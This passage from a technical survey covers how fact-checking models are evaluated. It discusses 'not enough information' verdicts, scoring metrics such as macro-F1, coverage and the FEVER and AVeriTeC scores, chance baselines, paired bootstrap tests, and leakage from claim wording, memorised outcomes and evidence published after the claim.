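In the zero-shot setting, Qwen labelled 52 of the 54 checked hard cases NEI, a recall of 0.963, partly because it chose NEI too often. Across the five versions of the test, it labelled 45.3% of the items NEI, but only 34.5% had that gold label. It labelled 9.3% Refuted, when the correct share was 22.6%. The published scores imply that about 27% of its NEI verdicts were wrong and that it recognised only about 38% of the Refuted claims.

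The 54 cases cannot reveal this weakness, because the right answer to all of them is "not enough information" (NEI), and a program that always gave that answer would score 100%. The version of Qwen trained on all five kinds of NEI evidence did worse on the 54 cases than the untrained model, but it was the better checker. It answered NEI for 34.3% of the items and Refuted for 22.7%, both close to the correct shares, and it recognised Refuted claims much more reliably.

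Training on empty markers badly damaged the model's ability to recognise hard NEI in all five runs. Anyone who tested it only on cases like its training data would have missed this, because it scored perfectly on empty markers. The model also got worse on the easy kinds it had not seen in training, and its average score over empty markers, unrelated passages and predictable positions fell from 0.845 to 0.559.

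In the study of repeated evidence deletion, Llama 3.1 8B learned to switch its verdict to "not enough information" after training on claims with their evidence removed. The test cases were also made by deletion, so the results do not show whether the improvement carries over to cases where the retrieved evidence is related to the claim but insufficient to judge it.

### What follows for zero-shot checkers

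A zero-shot checker never trains on a test's NEI cases, so it cannot learn the empty-marker shortcut the way the classifiers did. Without fine-tuning, Qwen scored almost as well on hard cases as on empty markers. The NEI-CAP results therefore imply that fine-tuning a model for fact checking can destroy an ability it had when only prompted, not that prompted models generally fail on hard NEI cases. Solved examples in a prompt might have a similar effect if the NEI example has no evidence, but the study did not test this.

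The results also do not establish that prompted models handle hard NEI well. They come from one prompted model, one main subject and 54 checked cases. With so few cases, 52 correct answers are compatible with a true recall of about 87% to 99%. The researchers had planned to train Llama 3.1 8B as well but dropped it because its NEI score changed by as much as 0.22 when they reordered the labels in the prompt, compared with at most 0.03 for Qwen.

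Pavlíček and colleagues cite one study in which large models answered questions despite insufficient retrieved text, and another in which even strong models did not reliably decline to answer reasoning questions. They also report that no system in the second AVeriTeC competition scored above 0.1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence. Those systems had to search for evidence themselves, so poor searches may explain some of the low scores.

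### A checklist for reporting NEI results

The same score for NEI can mean very different things depending on the evidence, so NEI-CAP comes with a checklist for anyone who publishes one. A report should give:

1. The method that produced the evidence for each NEI case.
2. Superficial differences between the evidence for NEI and for the other verdicts, such as its length or the number of words it shares with the claim.
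3. Which hard cases people have checked, with a margin of error if there are few of them.
4. A separate score for each kind of NEI evidence, including the lowest, alongside any overall score.
5. How often the checker labels NEI cases Supported and how often Refuted.
6. The model and any training it received.

The fifth item matters because a false Supported verdict can lead a user to trust a claim that the evidence leaves open. For a zero-shot checker, the list should also include how often the checker answers NEI when the evidence settles the claim, because without that figure Qwen's result on the 54 hard cases would look almost perfect.

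The researchers recommend using at least one easy kind of NEI evidence, as a control, and one hard kind that people have checked. The hard kind should resemble the evidence the checker will receive in use. A system that checks scientific claims needs abstracts that are on topic but neither support nor refute the claim, and one that combines facts from several pages needs evidence with one of those facts missing. Both systems may rarely receive empty evidence. When Niwa and colleagues searched their approved websites for pages on 1,913 claims, they found pages for all but two.

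## How verdicts are scored

Two reasonable scoring methods can rank the same two checkers in opposite orders, usually because they treat NEI differently. As an invented example, suppose two checkers judge the same 100 claims, of which 50 have the gold label Supported, 20 Refuted and 30 NEI. Checker A never answers NEI, while Checker B often does.

| Gold label | A: Supported | A: Refuted | A: NEI | B: Supported | B: Refuted | B: NEI |
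|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported (50) | 47 | 3 | 0 | 36 | 1 | 13 |
| Refuted (20) | 2 | 18 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 7 |
| NEI (30) | 16 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 24 |

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

*Accuracy* is the share of all claims that get the right verdict. A is right on 47 + 18 = 65 claims and B on 36 + 12 + 24 = 72, so their accuracies are 0.65 and 0.72.

Precision and recall are calculated separately for each verdict. A labels 35 claims Refuted and is right about 18, so its precision for Refuted is 0.51. It catches 18 of the 20 claims that are actually refuted, so its recall is 0.90. B has higher precision (12 of 15, or 0.80) and lower recall (12 of 20, or 0.60). Almost half of A's Refuted verdicts are wrong, mostly because it gives this verdict to 14 claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes.

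F1 combines the two numbers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall into a score that is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. A's F1 for Refuted is 0.65, while the ordinary average of 0.51 and 0.90 is 0.71. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three verdicts.

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| F1, Supported | 0.82 | 0.79 |
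| F1, Refuted | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| F1, NEI | 0 | 0.65 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.49 | 0.71 |

Checker A never answers "not enough information", so its precision for that verdict is 0 divided by 0, and scoring programs normally set the F1 to 0. This zero accounts for nearly all of the difference in macro-F1, because the two checkers have the same average F1, 0.74, over Supported and Refuted.

Macro-F1 gives each verdict equal weight, so the 20 Refuted claims affect the score as much as the 50 Supported ones. This keeps good results on common verdicts from masking poor results on a rare one, but it also makes the score unstable when a verdict is very rare. Niwa and colleagues switched to accuracy when they compared groups of claims, since one group had only eight Refuted claims. In that group, one claim changes the recall for Refuted by 12.5 percentage points.

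### Why the ranking reverses

Some researchers leave out the claims whose gold label is NEI and count every NEI verdict as wrong. On the remaining 70 claims, A has 65 right and B has 48, so A now leads. Others score a checker only on the claims where its verdict is Supported or Refuted, and report the share of claims that get one of these verdicts as its *coverage*. B gives one of these verdicts on 50 of the 70 claims and gets 48 right.

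| Scoring method | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 100 claims | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Macro-F1 on all 100 claims | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Gold-NEI claims dropped, NEI answers count as wrong | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Gold-NEI claims dropped, only answered claims count | 0.93 (100% coverage) | 0.96 (71% coverage) |

By returning NEI, B gets 24 more verdicts right on the undecidable claims and 17 fewer right on the decidable ones. Dropping the undecidable claims removes this gain but not the loss. Scoring only the answered claims also removes most of the loss, because the 20 decidable claims that B called NEI no longer count.

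Changing the share of NEI claims in the test can reverse the ranking of A and B, even with the same scoring method. B's recall for NEI is 0.80, and its accuracy on the decidable claims is 0.24 lower than A's. By the formula for when a third verdict raises accuracy, B is more accurate than A overall only if NEI claims make up more than 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.80), or about 23%, of the test.

Real test sets are often below that level. In AVeriTeC's 2025 test set of real-world claims, 22.2% are Supported, 71.9% are Refuted, 4.2% are NEI, and the rest are labeled as having conflicting evidence. If A and B kept the same error rates on the claims with the first three labels, A's accuracy would be 0.87 and B's 0.64.

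Macro-F1 also depends on the mix of labels. On the same AVeriTeC claims, A would score 0.57 and B 0.56, although B led by 0.22 in the original example. B would still recognise 80% of the NEI claims, but so few claims would be NEI that only about 10% of its NEI answers would be right. A macro-F1 score from one test set is a poor guide to how a checker will do on a different mix. The recall for each verdict is a better guide if the claims are about equally hard.

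### NEI as a verdict or as an abstention

The scoring methods differ because NEI can have two meanings. It can be a verdict about the evidence, which is right or wrong like any other verdict. It can also be an *abstention*, meaning that the checker declines to judge. An abstention is neither right nor wrong, so the scoring method has to specify how much to penalize it.

Whether "not enough information" (NEI) should be scored as a verdict or an abstention depends on the prompt and the gold labels. It should be scored as a verdict when the prompt defines it as insufficient evidence and people have labelled claims NEI. DeVerna and colleagues treated it as an abstention and left it out of macro-F1 because PolitiFact has no such label. Abstaining still lowered a model's score in their test, because each abstention reduces recall for the claim's gold label. A wrong truth label lowers the score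 more, because it also reduces precision for the label the model chose.

Accuracy on answered claims needs to be reported with coverage, because a checker could score 1.0 by answering only its easiest claim. Even with both numbers, it is hard to say whether B's 0.96 at 71% coverage is better than A's 0.93 at 100%. If A's output includes a confidence score, a researcher can drop the 20 decidable claims on which A is least confident and compare the checkers at equal coverage. If all five of A's errors are among those 20 claims, A scores 1.0 on the other 50. If A's confidence is unrelated to its errors, it still scores about 0.93.

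A curve of accuracy against coverage shows how accuracy changes as the least confident verdicts are dropped, where coverage is the share of verdicts kept. If the confidence score is useful, accuracy rises as coverage falls. A user can also use the curve to choose a level of coverage, such as the highest at which at least 95% of verdicts are right.

Coverage can also include the undecidable claims, which a checker meets in practice. In the example, A answers all 100 claims and is right on 65% of them, while B answers 56 and is right on 86% of those. Comparing published coverage figures therefore requires knowing whether the test set contained claims with the gold label NEI.

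### A penalty for wrong verdicts

Another way to score abstentions is to make wrong verdicts cost something. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points, and abstaining earns 0. If a checker's best verdict has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

p − c × (1 − p)

This is above 0 only if

p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, a wrong verdict cancels out a right one, and answering raises the expected score only if the verdict is more than 50% likely to be right. With c = 4, the verdict has to be more than 80% likely to be right. With c = 0, any guess is at least as good as abstaining.

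The table gives the total points for both checkers, first on the decidable claims alone and then on all 100. Every NEI answer counts as an abstention worth 0 points, and a Supported or Refuted verdict on an undecidable claim counts as wrong.

| Claims scored | Checker | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 decidable | A | 65 | 60 | 45 |
| 70 decidable | B | 48 | 46 | 40 |
| All 100 | A | 65 | 30 | −75 |
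| All 100 | B | 48 | 40 | 16 |

On the decidable claims, A still scores higher than B even with c = 4. A gives 20 more answers than B, adding 17 right verdicts and 3 wrong ones. So 85% of the extra answers are right, and with c = 4, extra answers raise the score if more than 80% of them are right. B would score higher only if c were greater than 17/3, or about 5.7.

When the test includes the undecidable claims, B scores better than A if c is above about 0.63. A gives a wrong verdict on all 30 of those claims, and B does so on 6. If a false accusation does much more harm than a missing verdict, as it might for a newspaper, A is the worse choice even though it is better at judging decidable claims.

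The rule assumes that the checker's probabilities are accurate. If a model assigns 95% confidence to verdicts that are right 70% of the time, it will answer under c = 4 when it should abstain. This assumption may often be false, since He et al. found that the models they tested assigned close to full confidence to most verdicts, including many wrong ones.

The scoring can also give a point for an NEI answer when NEI is the gold label. Suppose a checker assigns a probability of 0.6 to Supported, 0.3 to NEI and 0.1 to Refuted. With c = 1, answering Supported earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average and answering NEI earns 0.3, so NEI is the better answer even though Supported is twice as likely to be right.

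### Answers that a program cannot read

Before any of these calculations, a researcher has to decide what to do with an answer that contains no readable verdict. Suppose that on 10 of the 30 undecidable claims, Checker A prints a long explanation instead of a label. Its accuracy then depends on the rule:

| Rule for unreadable answers | A's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 0.65 |
| Leave those claims out | 0.72 |
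| Count them as NEI | 0.75 |

B's accuracy is 0.72, so A can score lower than B, the same or higher, depending on how unreadable answers are scored. Counting them as wrong is the safest rule for comparing finished systems, since an unreadable answer gives the user no verdict. Recovering the verdict from the answer's text makes more sense if the aim is to measure how well a model judges evidence.

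Six of the 15 models that DeVerna and colleagues tested returned a total of 1,035 answers in a broken format, 675 of them from the smallest Llama. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to extract the verdicts from these answers, checked 109 of them by hand and found no mistakes. They also dropped any claim for which at least one model had returned no valid output in at least one condition, which removed only 16 of 6,153 claims from the smaller of their two samples. Every model was therefore scored on the same claims. This method would be worse if many answers were missing, because the model that failed most often would largely determine which claims remained, and those might be the easy ones.

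### The FEVER score

The scores described so far don't measure how a checker reached its verdict. For a Supported or Refuted verdict, the FEVER score also requires the checker to provide at least one complete set of the evidence sentences that annotators recorded. An NEI verdict needs no evidence.

Supporting the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA requires two sentences from different pages. One places the riots in Los Angeles County, and the other describes that county as the most populous. A program that answers Supported but submits only one of these sentences scores zero for the claim.

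*The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of the first competition that used the FEVER score. The winner labelled 68.21% of the claims correctly and had a FEVER score of 64.21%. The evidence requirement lowered other teams' scores far more. Two systems had almost the same label accuracy, 57.45% and 57.32%, but FEVER scores of 49.06% and 22.89%.

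Submitting irrelevant sentences does not lower the FEVER score, so a program can submit many to improve its chance of including the right ones. Annotators had recorded only 22% of the second-placed system's submitted sentences as evidence. The organisers reported sentence precision separately.

The score also depends on how complete the annotators' lists of evidence are. After the competition, volunteers examined sentences that the systems had submitted for 618 claims. They found 308 further sets of evidence for Supported and Refuted claims, so systems could have lost points for submitting valid evidence. They also found that 87 claims labelled NEI should have been Supported or Refuted. Such errors are probably less common in FEVER as a whole, because the organisers mainly chose claims that many systems had got wrong.

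Researchers can use the same method when the evidence is already in the prompt by asking the model to cite the sentences it relied on. A later competition that used FEVEROUS claims also required evidence for NEI verdicts, which removes the advantage of answering NEI whenever a search fails.

### The AVeriTeC score

The web often has many pages that could settle a real-world claim, so a program cannot simply compare sentence numbers. The AVeriTeC score gives a point for a correct verdict only if the submitted evidence is similar enough to the annotators' evidence. Unlike the FEVER score, it applies this condition to NEI verdicts as well. The method for measuring similarity has changed, so scores from different years are not comparable.

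#### Matching words

In the first competition, a program paired the submitted questions and answers with the annotators' and used the METEOR metric to measure how many words they shared. According to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), 18 of the 21 entries beat the organisers' baseline, and the winner scored 63%.

The GPT-4o system by Rothermel and colleagues won, but their own tests exposed a weakness in the metric. They removed the search from their system, so that the model answered its questions from memory. On the 500 development claims, the similarity score of its questions and answers fell only from 33.2 to 32.0, and the AVeriTeC score only from 58.8% to 53.0%. With Llama 3, the version without a search scored slightly higher, at 40.8% against 40.2%. A model could therefore get most of the credit for evidence by writing plausible answers in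 the expected style.

Scoring evidence by matching words can also penalise good evidence. To compare alcohol consumption in South Africa with that in other countries, one program might give the country's rank in Africa and another might give litres per person. Either could settle the same claim, but the two pieces of evidence share few words.

#### Matching facts

Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025), in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, replaced METEOR with a method from *Ev2R* (2024). A language model splits the annotators' evidence into single facts and decides whether the submitted evidence supports each one:

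evidence recall = reference facts that the submitted evidence supports / all reference facts

A correct verdict earns a point if this recall is above 0.5. If the annotators' evidence contains four facts, a checker with the right verdict needs evidence for at least three of them, since two would give exactly 0.5. Extra facts don't lower the score, but only the first ten pieces of evidence count.

The seven competing systems used open models and had to run on a single graphics processor, taking at most a minute per claim on average. The winner, from the Czech Technical University (CTU), scored 33.17%, compared with 20.23% for the baseline. The winning score cannot be compared directly with the previous year's 63%, because the metric, the claims and the permitted models had all changed.

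Ullrich and Drchal (2025), in *AIC CTU@FEVER 8*, give both versions of the score for five systems on the 2025 claims:

| System | Score with word matching | Score with fact matching |
|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| HUMANE | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.20 |

The system that scores highest under word matching scores lowest under fact matching. For a claim of a given difficulty, the choice of metric can therefore affect the ranking more than the quality of the verdicts does.

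The fact-matching score agrees moderately with human ratings, which is better than word matching did. Human raters compared 198 pieces of submitted evidence with the annotators' evidence. The correlation between the automatic score and their ratings of how much the evidence covered was 0.40, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. The year before, the correlation with word matching was close to 0. In one case, the submitted evidence gave figures that contradicted the annotators' but still scored high because the wording was similar.

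The raters also chose a verdict based on the evidence that each system had submitted. When they thought this evidence did not settle the claim, the system had answered NEI only 24% of the time and Supported or Refuted 70% of the time. Comparing a system's verdict with the raters' is arguably fairer than comparing it with the gold label, which depends on pages that the system may never have found. However, it requires new human ratings for every system.

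#### Claims with images

The newest competition in the series tests claims that combine text with an image. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) again uses evidence recall, but with a threshold of 0.3. If the annotators' evidence includes an image, a model rates how similar the submitted image is to it from 0 to 10, and a rating below 8 cancels the match. The best of six systems scored 0.5455, and the baseline scored 0.1136.

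The winning system scored 0 on NEI claims, while the baseline, which came last overall, scored highest, at 0.19. There were only about 21 such claims, so 0.19 represents four of them. A system can also score low here if it answers NEI correctly but does not find the annotators' evidence.

The automatic score agreed with human raters less than it did in the text competition. Its correlation with their ratings of coverage was 0.31, while the correlation between two human raters was 0.50. For the winning system, the automatic score's correlation with the ratings was 0.06. That system submitted text without images, and raters often considered the text sufficient even where the annotators had included an image. Small differences in these scores are therefore weak grounds for preferring one system to another.

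### Chance baselines

A score means little unless we know what a program could score without reading the claims. We can easily calculate the scores of two such programs, one that picks verdicts at random and one that always gives the most common gold label.

| Test set | Most common label | Accuracy of always giving it |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (2018 competition) | None, all three equal | 33% |
| JSFactCheckBench | Supported | 53% |
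| AVeriTeC (2025 competition) | Refuted | 72% |
| AVerImaTeC (2026 competition) | Refuted | 78% |

An accuracy of 70% would have been a good result on FEVER in 2018, but on the 2025 AVeriTeC claims it would be worse than giving every claim the same verdict. On JSFactCheckBench, the six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were 65% to 75% accurate when given a whole page. The weakest model was only 11 percentage points more accurate than a program that always answers Supported, though it was well above the 33% expected from random verdicts.

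Macro-F1 reverses the ranking of the two baselines. On JSFactCheckBench, random verdicts score 0.313, while always answering Supported scores 0.232 because its F1 is 0 for the other two verdicts. A report should compare each score with the stronger baseline for that metric.

Although the FEVER score requires evidence for other verdicts, it accepts NEI without any, so a program that always answers NEI scores 33.33% without reading anything. In the 2018 competition, eight of the 23 teams scored lower than that, as did the organisers' baseline, at 27.45%, and the first system that Thorne and colleagues built for FEVER. Most of these systems still labelled more than a third of the claims correctly, which the FEVER score alone would not have shown.

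### Differences that could be chance

With only 100 claims, the difference between B's accuracy of 0.72 and A's of 0.65 could easily be due to luck. A paired test uses only the claims that exactly one checker gets right. Here, B alone is right on at least 24 claims and A alone on at least 17. If the checkers were equally accurate, each of these 41 claims would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 17 would occur about 35% of the time. A's lead on the decidable claims is much harder to attribute to luck. Even in the least favourable case, a split of 22 to 5, equally accurate checkers would produce a split at least that uneven less than 0.2% of the time.

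The coin-toss calculation assumes that the claims are independent, which is often false. The 1,738 scored claims in JSFactCheckBench come from answers to only 85 questions, about 20 claims per question. Claims about the same rumour often share web pages, so a model that misunderstands one claim may get several wrong. Treating the claims as independent makes the results look more certain than they are.

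A standard formula estimates how many independent claims a grouped sample is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of claims, m the number per group, and ρ the correlation between results within a group. If ρ were 0.1, a value invented for illustration, the 1,738 claims would give about as much precision as 590 independent ones. For a model with 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error would grow from about 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points. Even a weak correlation widens the margin noticeably when the groups are large.

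Niwa and colleagues deal with this by using a *paired bootstrap* over questions. To compare two models in this way, a program does the following:

1. It draws 85 questions at random from the 85 in the test set. It can draw the same question more than once, and it leaves others out.
2. It takes all the claims that belong to each question it has drawn.
3. It calculates both models' scores on these claims and records the difference.
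4. It repeats this 10,000 times.

If nearly all the score differences favour the same model, the result probably doesn't depend on which questions happened to be in the test. Niwa and colleagues used the usual cut-off of p < 0.05. The method is paired because both models are scored on the same questions in each draw, so a draw with many hard questions lowers both scores. It also works for macro-F1, which has no simple formula for its margin of error.

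By this test, no two of the four best models differed significantly in overall accuracy when they had a whole page of evidence, so the data do not support ranking them. Their accuracies were between 74.1% and 74.6%, and two of the four were open models with 8 billion parameters.

The right group to draw depends on how the test set's claims were obtained. For FEVER, the group would be all claims that annotators wrote from the same Wikipedia page. Thorne and colleagues already kept these claims in the same part of the data, so that a classifier could not be trained on some and tested on the rest. Claims taken from chatbot answers should be grouped by question rather than by answer, because two answers to one question can contain nearly the same claims.

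## When a correct verdict does not show that the claim was checked

A checker gets the same score for a correct verdict whether it compares the claim with the evidence or ignores the evidence. Suppose the claim "The mayor did not attend the 2020 summit" has the gold label Refuted. A model could get this right because claims with "did not" are often false, or because it remembers news reports about the summit. It could also rely on an article published a year after the claim, or copy the ruling from a fact-checker's web page. A correct verdict reached in any of these ways does not show that the model could judge a new claim from the evidence available at the time. *Leakage* is information about the answer that reaches the checker in a way it would not reach a real fact checker.

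### Clues in the wording of a claim

FEVER's annotators often made true claims false by negating them, so a claim's wording can indicate its verdict. In the training claims, 83% of the occurrences of "did not" are in claims labelled Refuted, as are 90% of the occurrences of "yet to". In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained the classifier BERT on the claims alone. It got 61.7% of the verdicts right without any evidence, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same verdict. The leading system of the time, which read the evidence, scored only about eight points higher.

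BERT was trained on Wikipedia, which might have supplied some of the facts. To test this, Schuster and colleagues trained a simpler classifier with word representations learned from a large body of text, and again with random ones, which carry no outside knowledge. It scored 57.3% with the learned representations and 54.1% with the random ones, so most of its advantage over the 33.3% baseline came from patterns in FEVER's own claims.

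Their control is a *symmetric test set*, in which every claim appears with evidence for it and evidence against it:

| Claim | Evidence that Aristotle studied in Athens | Invented evidence that he never went there |
|---|---|---|
| "Aristotle spent time in Athens." | Supported | Refuted |
| "Aristotle did not visit Athens." | Refuted | Supported |

A classifier that sees only the claim can score no better than 50% on the symmetric set. Three classifiers that read the evidence scored 81% to 86% on ordinary Supported and Refuted claims from FEVER, but only 56% to 59% on the symmetric set. Wording clues may not explain the whole drop, because some of the evidence in the set contradicts well-known facts, and a classifier that relied on memorized facts would also do badly.

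A zero-shot checker cannot learn from a test set's labelled claims that "did not" usually means Refuted. But its general training data could have included the test set, or it could be more likely to reject certain kinds of sentences in general. Newer test sets still contain such clues. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared checkers, including some given only the claim, on four test sets. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100.

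| Test set | Random verdicts | Word-count classifier, claim only | Llama 3.1 70B, claim only | Llama 3.1 70B, with search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC | 23.3 | 37.1 | 43.4 | 43.2 |
| SciFact | 33.2 | 39.6 | 39.3 | 44.9 |
| ClimateCheck | 32.8 | 59.5 | 44.8 | 32.0 |
| ClimateFEVER | 21.8 | 36.8 | 17.5 | 34.7 |

ClimateCheck pairs social media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts. The word-count classifier's only information about the climate came from its training claims, yet it beat every system that searched for evidence, including two from the 2025 AVeriTeC competition, which scored 31.4 and 28.7. The words in these posts must therefore predict their labels fairly well.

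It is less clear whether prompted models use such clues. Llama scored better than random verdicts on three of the test sets when it saw only the claim, but it could have remembered the facts. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, judged 51 of 63 AVeriTeC claims correctly without evidence, and it too could have done so from memory. It got 55 right with the annotators' evidence and only 24 with search results.

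Usmanova and colleagues attribute the low score with search results to poor evidence. But some of the verdicts scored as errors may have come from good checking, because "not enough information" was the right verdict wherever the search results did not settle the claim.

Giving a model the claim without the evidence shows when its score does not depend on the evidence, but not why. A researcher can test whether a prompted model reads the evidence by keeping the claim fixed and changing the detail that should decide the verdict. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, did something similar with answers that cite technical standards. A model had to notice when an answer relied on a standard that a newer one had replaced. They also asked about a date before the replacement, when the same answer was correct, and included cases where a newer standard had amended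 the old one without replacing it.

A model that objects to every old document would catch all the errors but fail these controls. In an early trial, changing the date exposed an open model that did almost exactly this. Shah and colleagues also gave credit for catching an error only if the model named the replacement as the reason. A fact-checking test could copy this by asking the model which sentence decides the verdict.

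### Remembered outcomes

A model's training data may include the outcome of a news story, or even a fact-checker's article about the claim. Closed-book scores, such as the accuracy of up to 0.83 that Bernardelle and colleagues measured on climate claims, don't show whether the model relied on such text or on other clues. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) tried to separate the two by hiding names.

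In one test, Qwen3-14B judged whether AVeriTeC claims were true or false without seeing any evidence. It then judged the same claims again after a program had replaced people, places, dates and other named items with placeholders. The test used 2,554 claims that contained at least one such item and had the gold label Supported or Refuted.

| Measure | Names visible | Names masked | Always answering Refuted |
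|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.710 | 0.678 | 0.679 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.640 | 0.502 | 0.405 |
| Recall, Supported | 0.421 | 0.131 | 0 |
| Recall, Refuted | 0.846 | 0.937 | 1 |

Masking the names lowered Qwen's accuracy by only three percentage points because a gain on Refuted claims offset much of the loss on Supported ones. With the names masked, Qwen answered "false" to more than nine claims in ten. It got about 238 fewer of the 819 Supported claims right but about 158 more of the 1,735 Refuted ones, a net loss of 80 claims. Qwen was doing no better than a program that always answers Refuted, but the small change in accuracy would suggest that it did not need the names. Reporting recall for each verdict would show how many more Supported claims it got wrong.

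One claim was that the American rapper Kanye West was running for president in 2020. Qwen gave "true" a probability of 1.00 with the names visible and 0.00 with them masked.

Masking also removes useful information. Nobody can tell whether an unnamed rapper ran for president of an unnamed country, so "false" may be a sensible guess rather than a sign that the model can no longer use memorized facts. Lu and Setiawan tested this with a control model, GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in December 2017, before 97.5% of the claims. Because GPT-2-XL could not have memorized the outcomes of those claims, a fall in its recall would have measured only the loss of information. Instead, its recall on Supported claims rose from 0.394 to 0.686. Phi-4, a newer model that could have learned the outcomes, had a fall in recall like Qwen's, from 0.277 to 0.039. Lu and Setiawan conclude that memory explains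 most of Qwen's drop.

GPT-2-XL is a weak control because it may have been unable to use the names. With the names visible, its accuracy was 0.606, worse than always answering Refuted. A capable model that had never learned the outcome could still use the names legitimately, for example to judge whether this rapper was likely to run for office. A better control would be a model as capable as Qwen whose training data ended before the claims were made.

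Lu and Setiawan also point out that masking lowered Qwen's probability of "true" by 0.279 on Supported claims but by only 0.089 on Refuted ones, whereas a general drift towards "false" should lower both equally. But Qwen already rejected most of the Refuted claims, so their probabilities had less room to fall. The experiment shows that Qwen's correct "true" answers depend heavily on names, but it is less certain how many of those answers came from remembered outcomes.

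The researchers then tried to remove information about outcomes from a small classifier trained on Qwen's internal representations of the claims and evidence. They measured leakage by how much better another program could predict a summary of what had happened when it was given the classifier's representation as well as the evidence. Narrowing that representation from eight numbers to two cut leakage from 0.168 to 0.046 and lowered macro-F1 from 0.607 to 0.577. Penalizing the same information during training removed less of it for a similar drop in macro-F1. About 0.03 of the leakage remained in everything they tried. Someone who only prompts a model cannot use either method.

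#### Claims newer than the model

A more practical control is to test a model on claims made after its training data ends. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a test set for this purpose that gains 1,000 claims every quarter. Each claim has a score from −1 for false or misleading to 1 for sound, and the main measure is the average squared error of a model's score. Without web search, the models' average error rose from roughly 0.6 on claims from before their training data ended to more than 0.8 on later ones. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it rose from about 0.3 to more than 0.7. Newer claims more often include videos, which are harder to check, but the error also rose on text-only claims.

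*RealFactBench* (2025) reports a similar drop for GPT-4o, from 70% accuracy on claims from before 2024 to 49% on claims from after 2025. Some of the drop could be because the newer claims are harder. Other studies have found mixed results, and at least one found no abrupt fall in accuracy where the training data ended.

A new claim can also rest on old facts. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. Each model wrote a fact-checking article about each claim from memory, and the study compared the evidence in these articles with that in professional fact-checkers' articles. For 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model and the measure of similarity, the evidence matched closely enough to suggest that the model had already learned the relevant facts.

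Macro-F1 was up to 11.3 points higher on claims with such a match than on the others. Memory may not account for all of this gap, because a claim that follows from well-known facts is probably easier to check by any method. The matching is also approximate, agreeing with human judgements on only 76% to 82% of a sample. Still, the result is a good reason to test even new claims closed-book and report separately on those the model can already judge.

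### Evidence from after the claim

In April 2020, Facebook removed posts claiming that COVID-19 had been manufactured in a laboratory. It allowed them again in May 2021, after people had begun to take the possibility of a laboratory leak seriously. A reader asking about the claim today should get the later evidence, but a test of how well a checker would have done in April 2020 should exclude it, because no fact checker had it then.

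AVeriTeC does not give a publication date for every page, so Lu and Setiawan recovered dates from web addresses and data in the pages. They found a reliable date for 2,232 of 5,565 pieces of evidence, and 19% of the dated pieces were later than the claim. They then gave Qwen3-14B up to five pieces of evidence per claim, first using only evidence they could date to the day of the claim or earlier, and then using all the evidence.

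| Claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, all evidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some earlier evidence found | 1,152 | 0.824 | 0.855 | 0.031 |
| No earlier evidence found | 1,361 | 0.746 | 0.835 | 0.090 |
| All | 2,513 | 0.782 | 0.844 | 0.063 |

Only the 3.1-point gain is hindsight in the strict sense, because Qwen had evidence for those claims both with and without the date filter. Even that is an upper limit, since the filter also removed pages that were old enough but had no usable date. These claims are 46% of the total, so they contribute about 1.4 points of the overall 6.3-point gain. The rest comes from claims for which Qwen had no evidence under the date filter, either because nothing had appeared yet or because the researchers could not date the pages that had.

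An evidence-only rule does not protect against this kind of leakage, because it makes the model rely more on all the supplied text, including any that should have been filtered out. When Lu and Setiawan told Qwen to use only the supplied evidence, the gain in macro-F1 from unfiltered evidence grew from 7.9 to 9.0 points.

On QuanTemp++, a set of claims about numbers, unfiltered evidence changed accuracy by only 0.05 points. Little of it was later evidence, so this result does not show that the model can disregard such evidence. The date filter would have kept 91% of the evidence, and 70% of the claims had the same five pieces with or without the filter, compared with only 19% on AVeriTeC. The size of the effect therefore depends on how the makers of a test set collected the evidence, and researchers have to measure it for each test set.

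Restricting a search engine to pages from before a certain date does not reliably exclude later information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) tested this with 393 questions about events whose outcomes were already known. With Google's date filter on, at least one page contained important later information for 71% of the questions, and at least one revealed the answer for 41%. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figures were 81% and 55%.

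Pages can change after their listed date, and sites add links to newer stories. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a page dated January 2024 that includes the Nobel Peace Prize announcement from that October. The order of search results can also leak information. A search for "October 7" limited to pages from before 2022 returned prominent articles about conflict in the Middle East, although the date became associated with it only in 2023. It is safer to save copies of web pages at a known time and let the checker search only those copies, ranked without later data.

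### Evidence that contains a ruling

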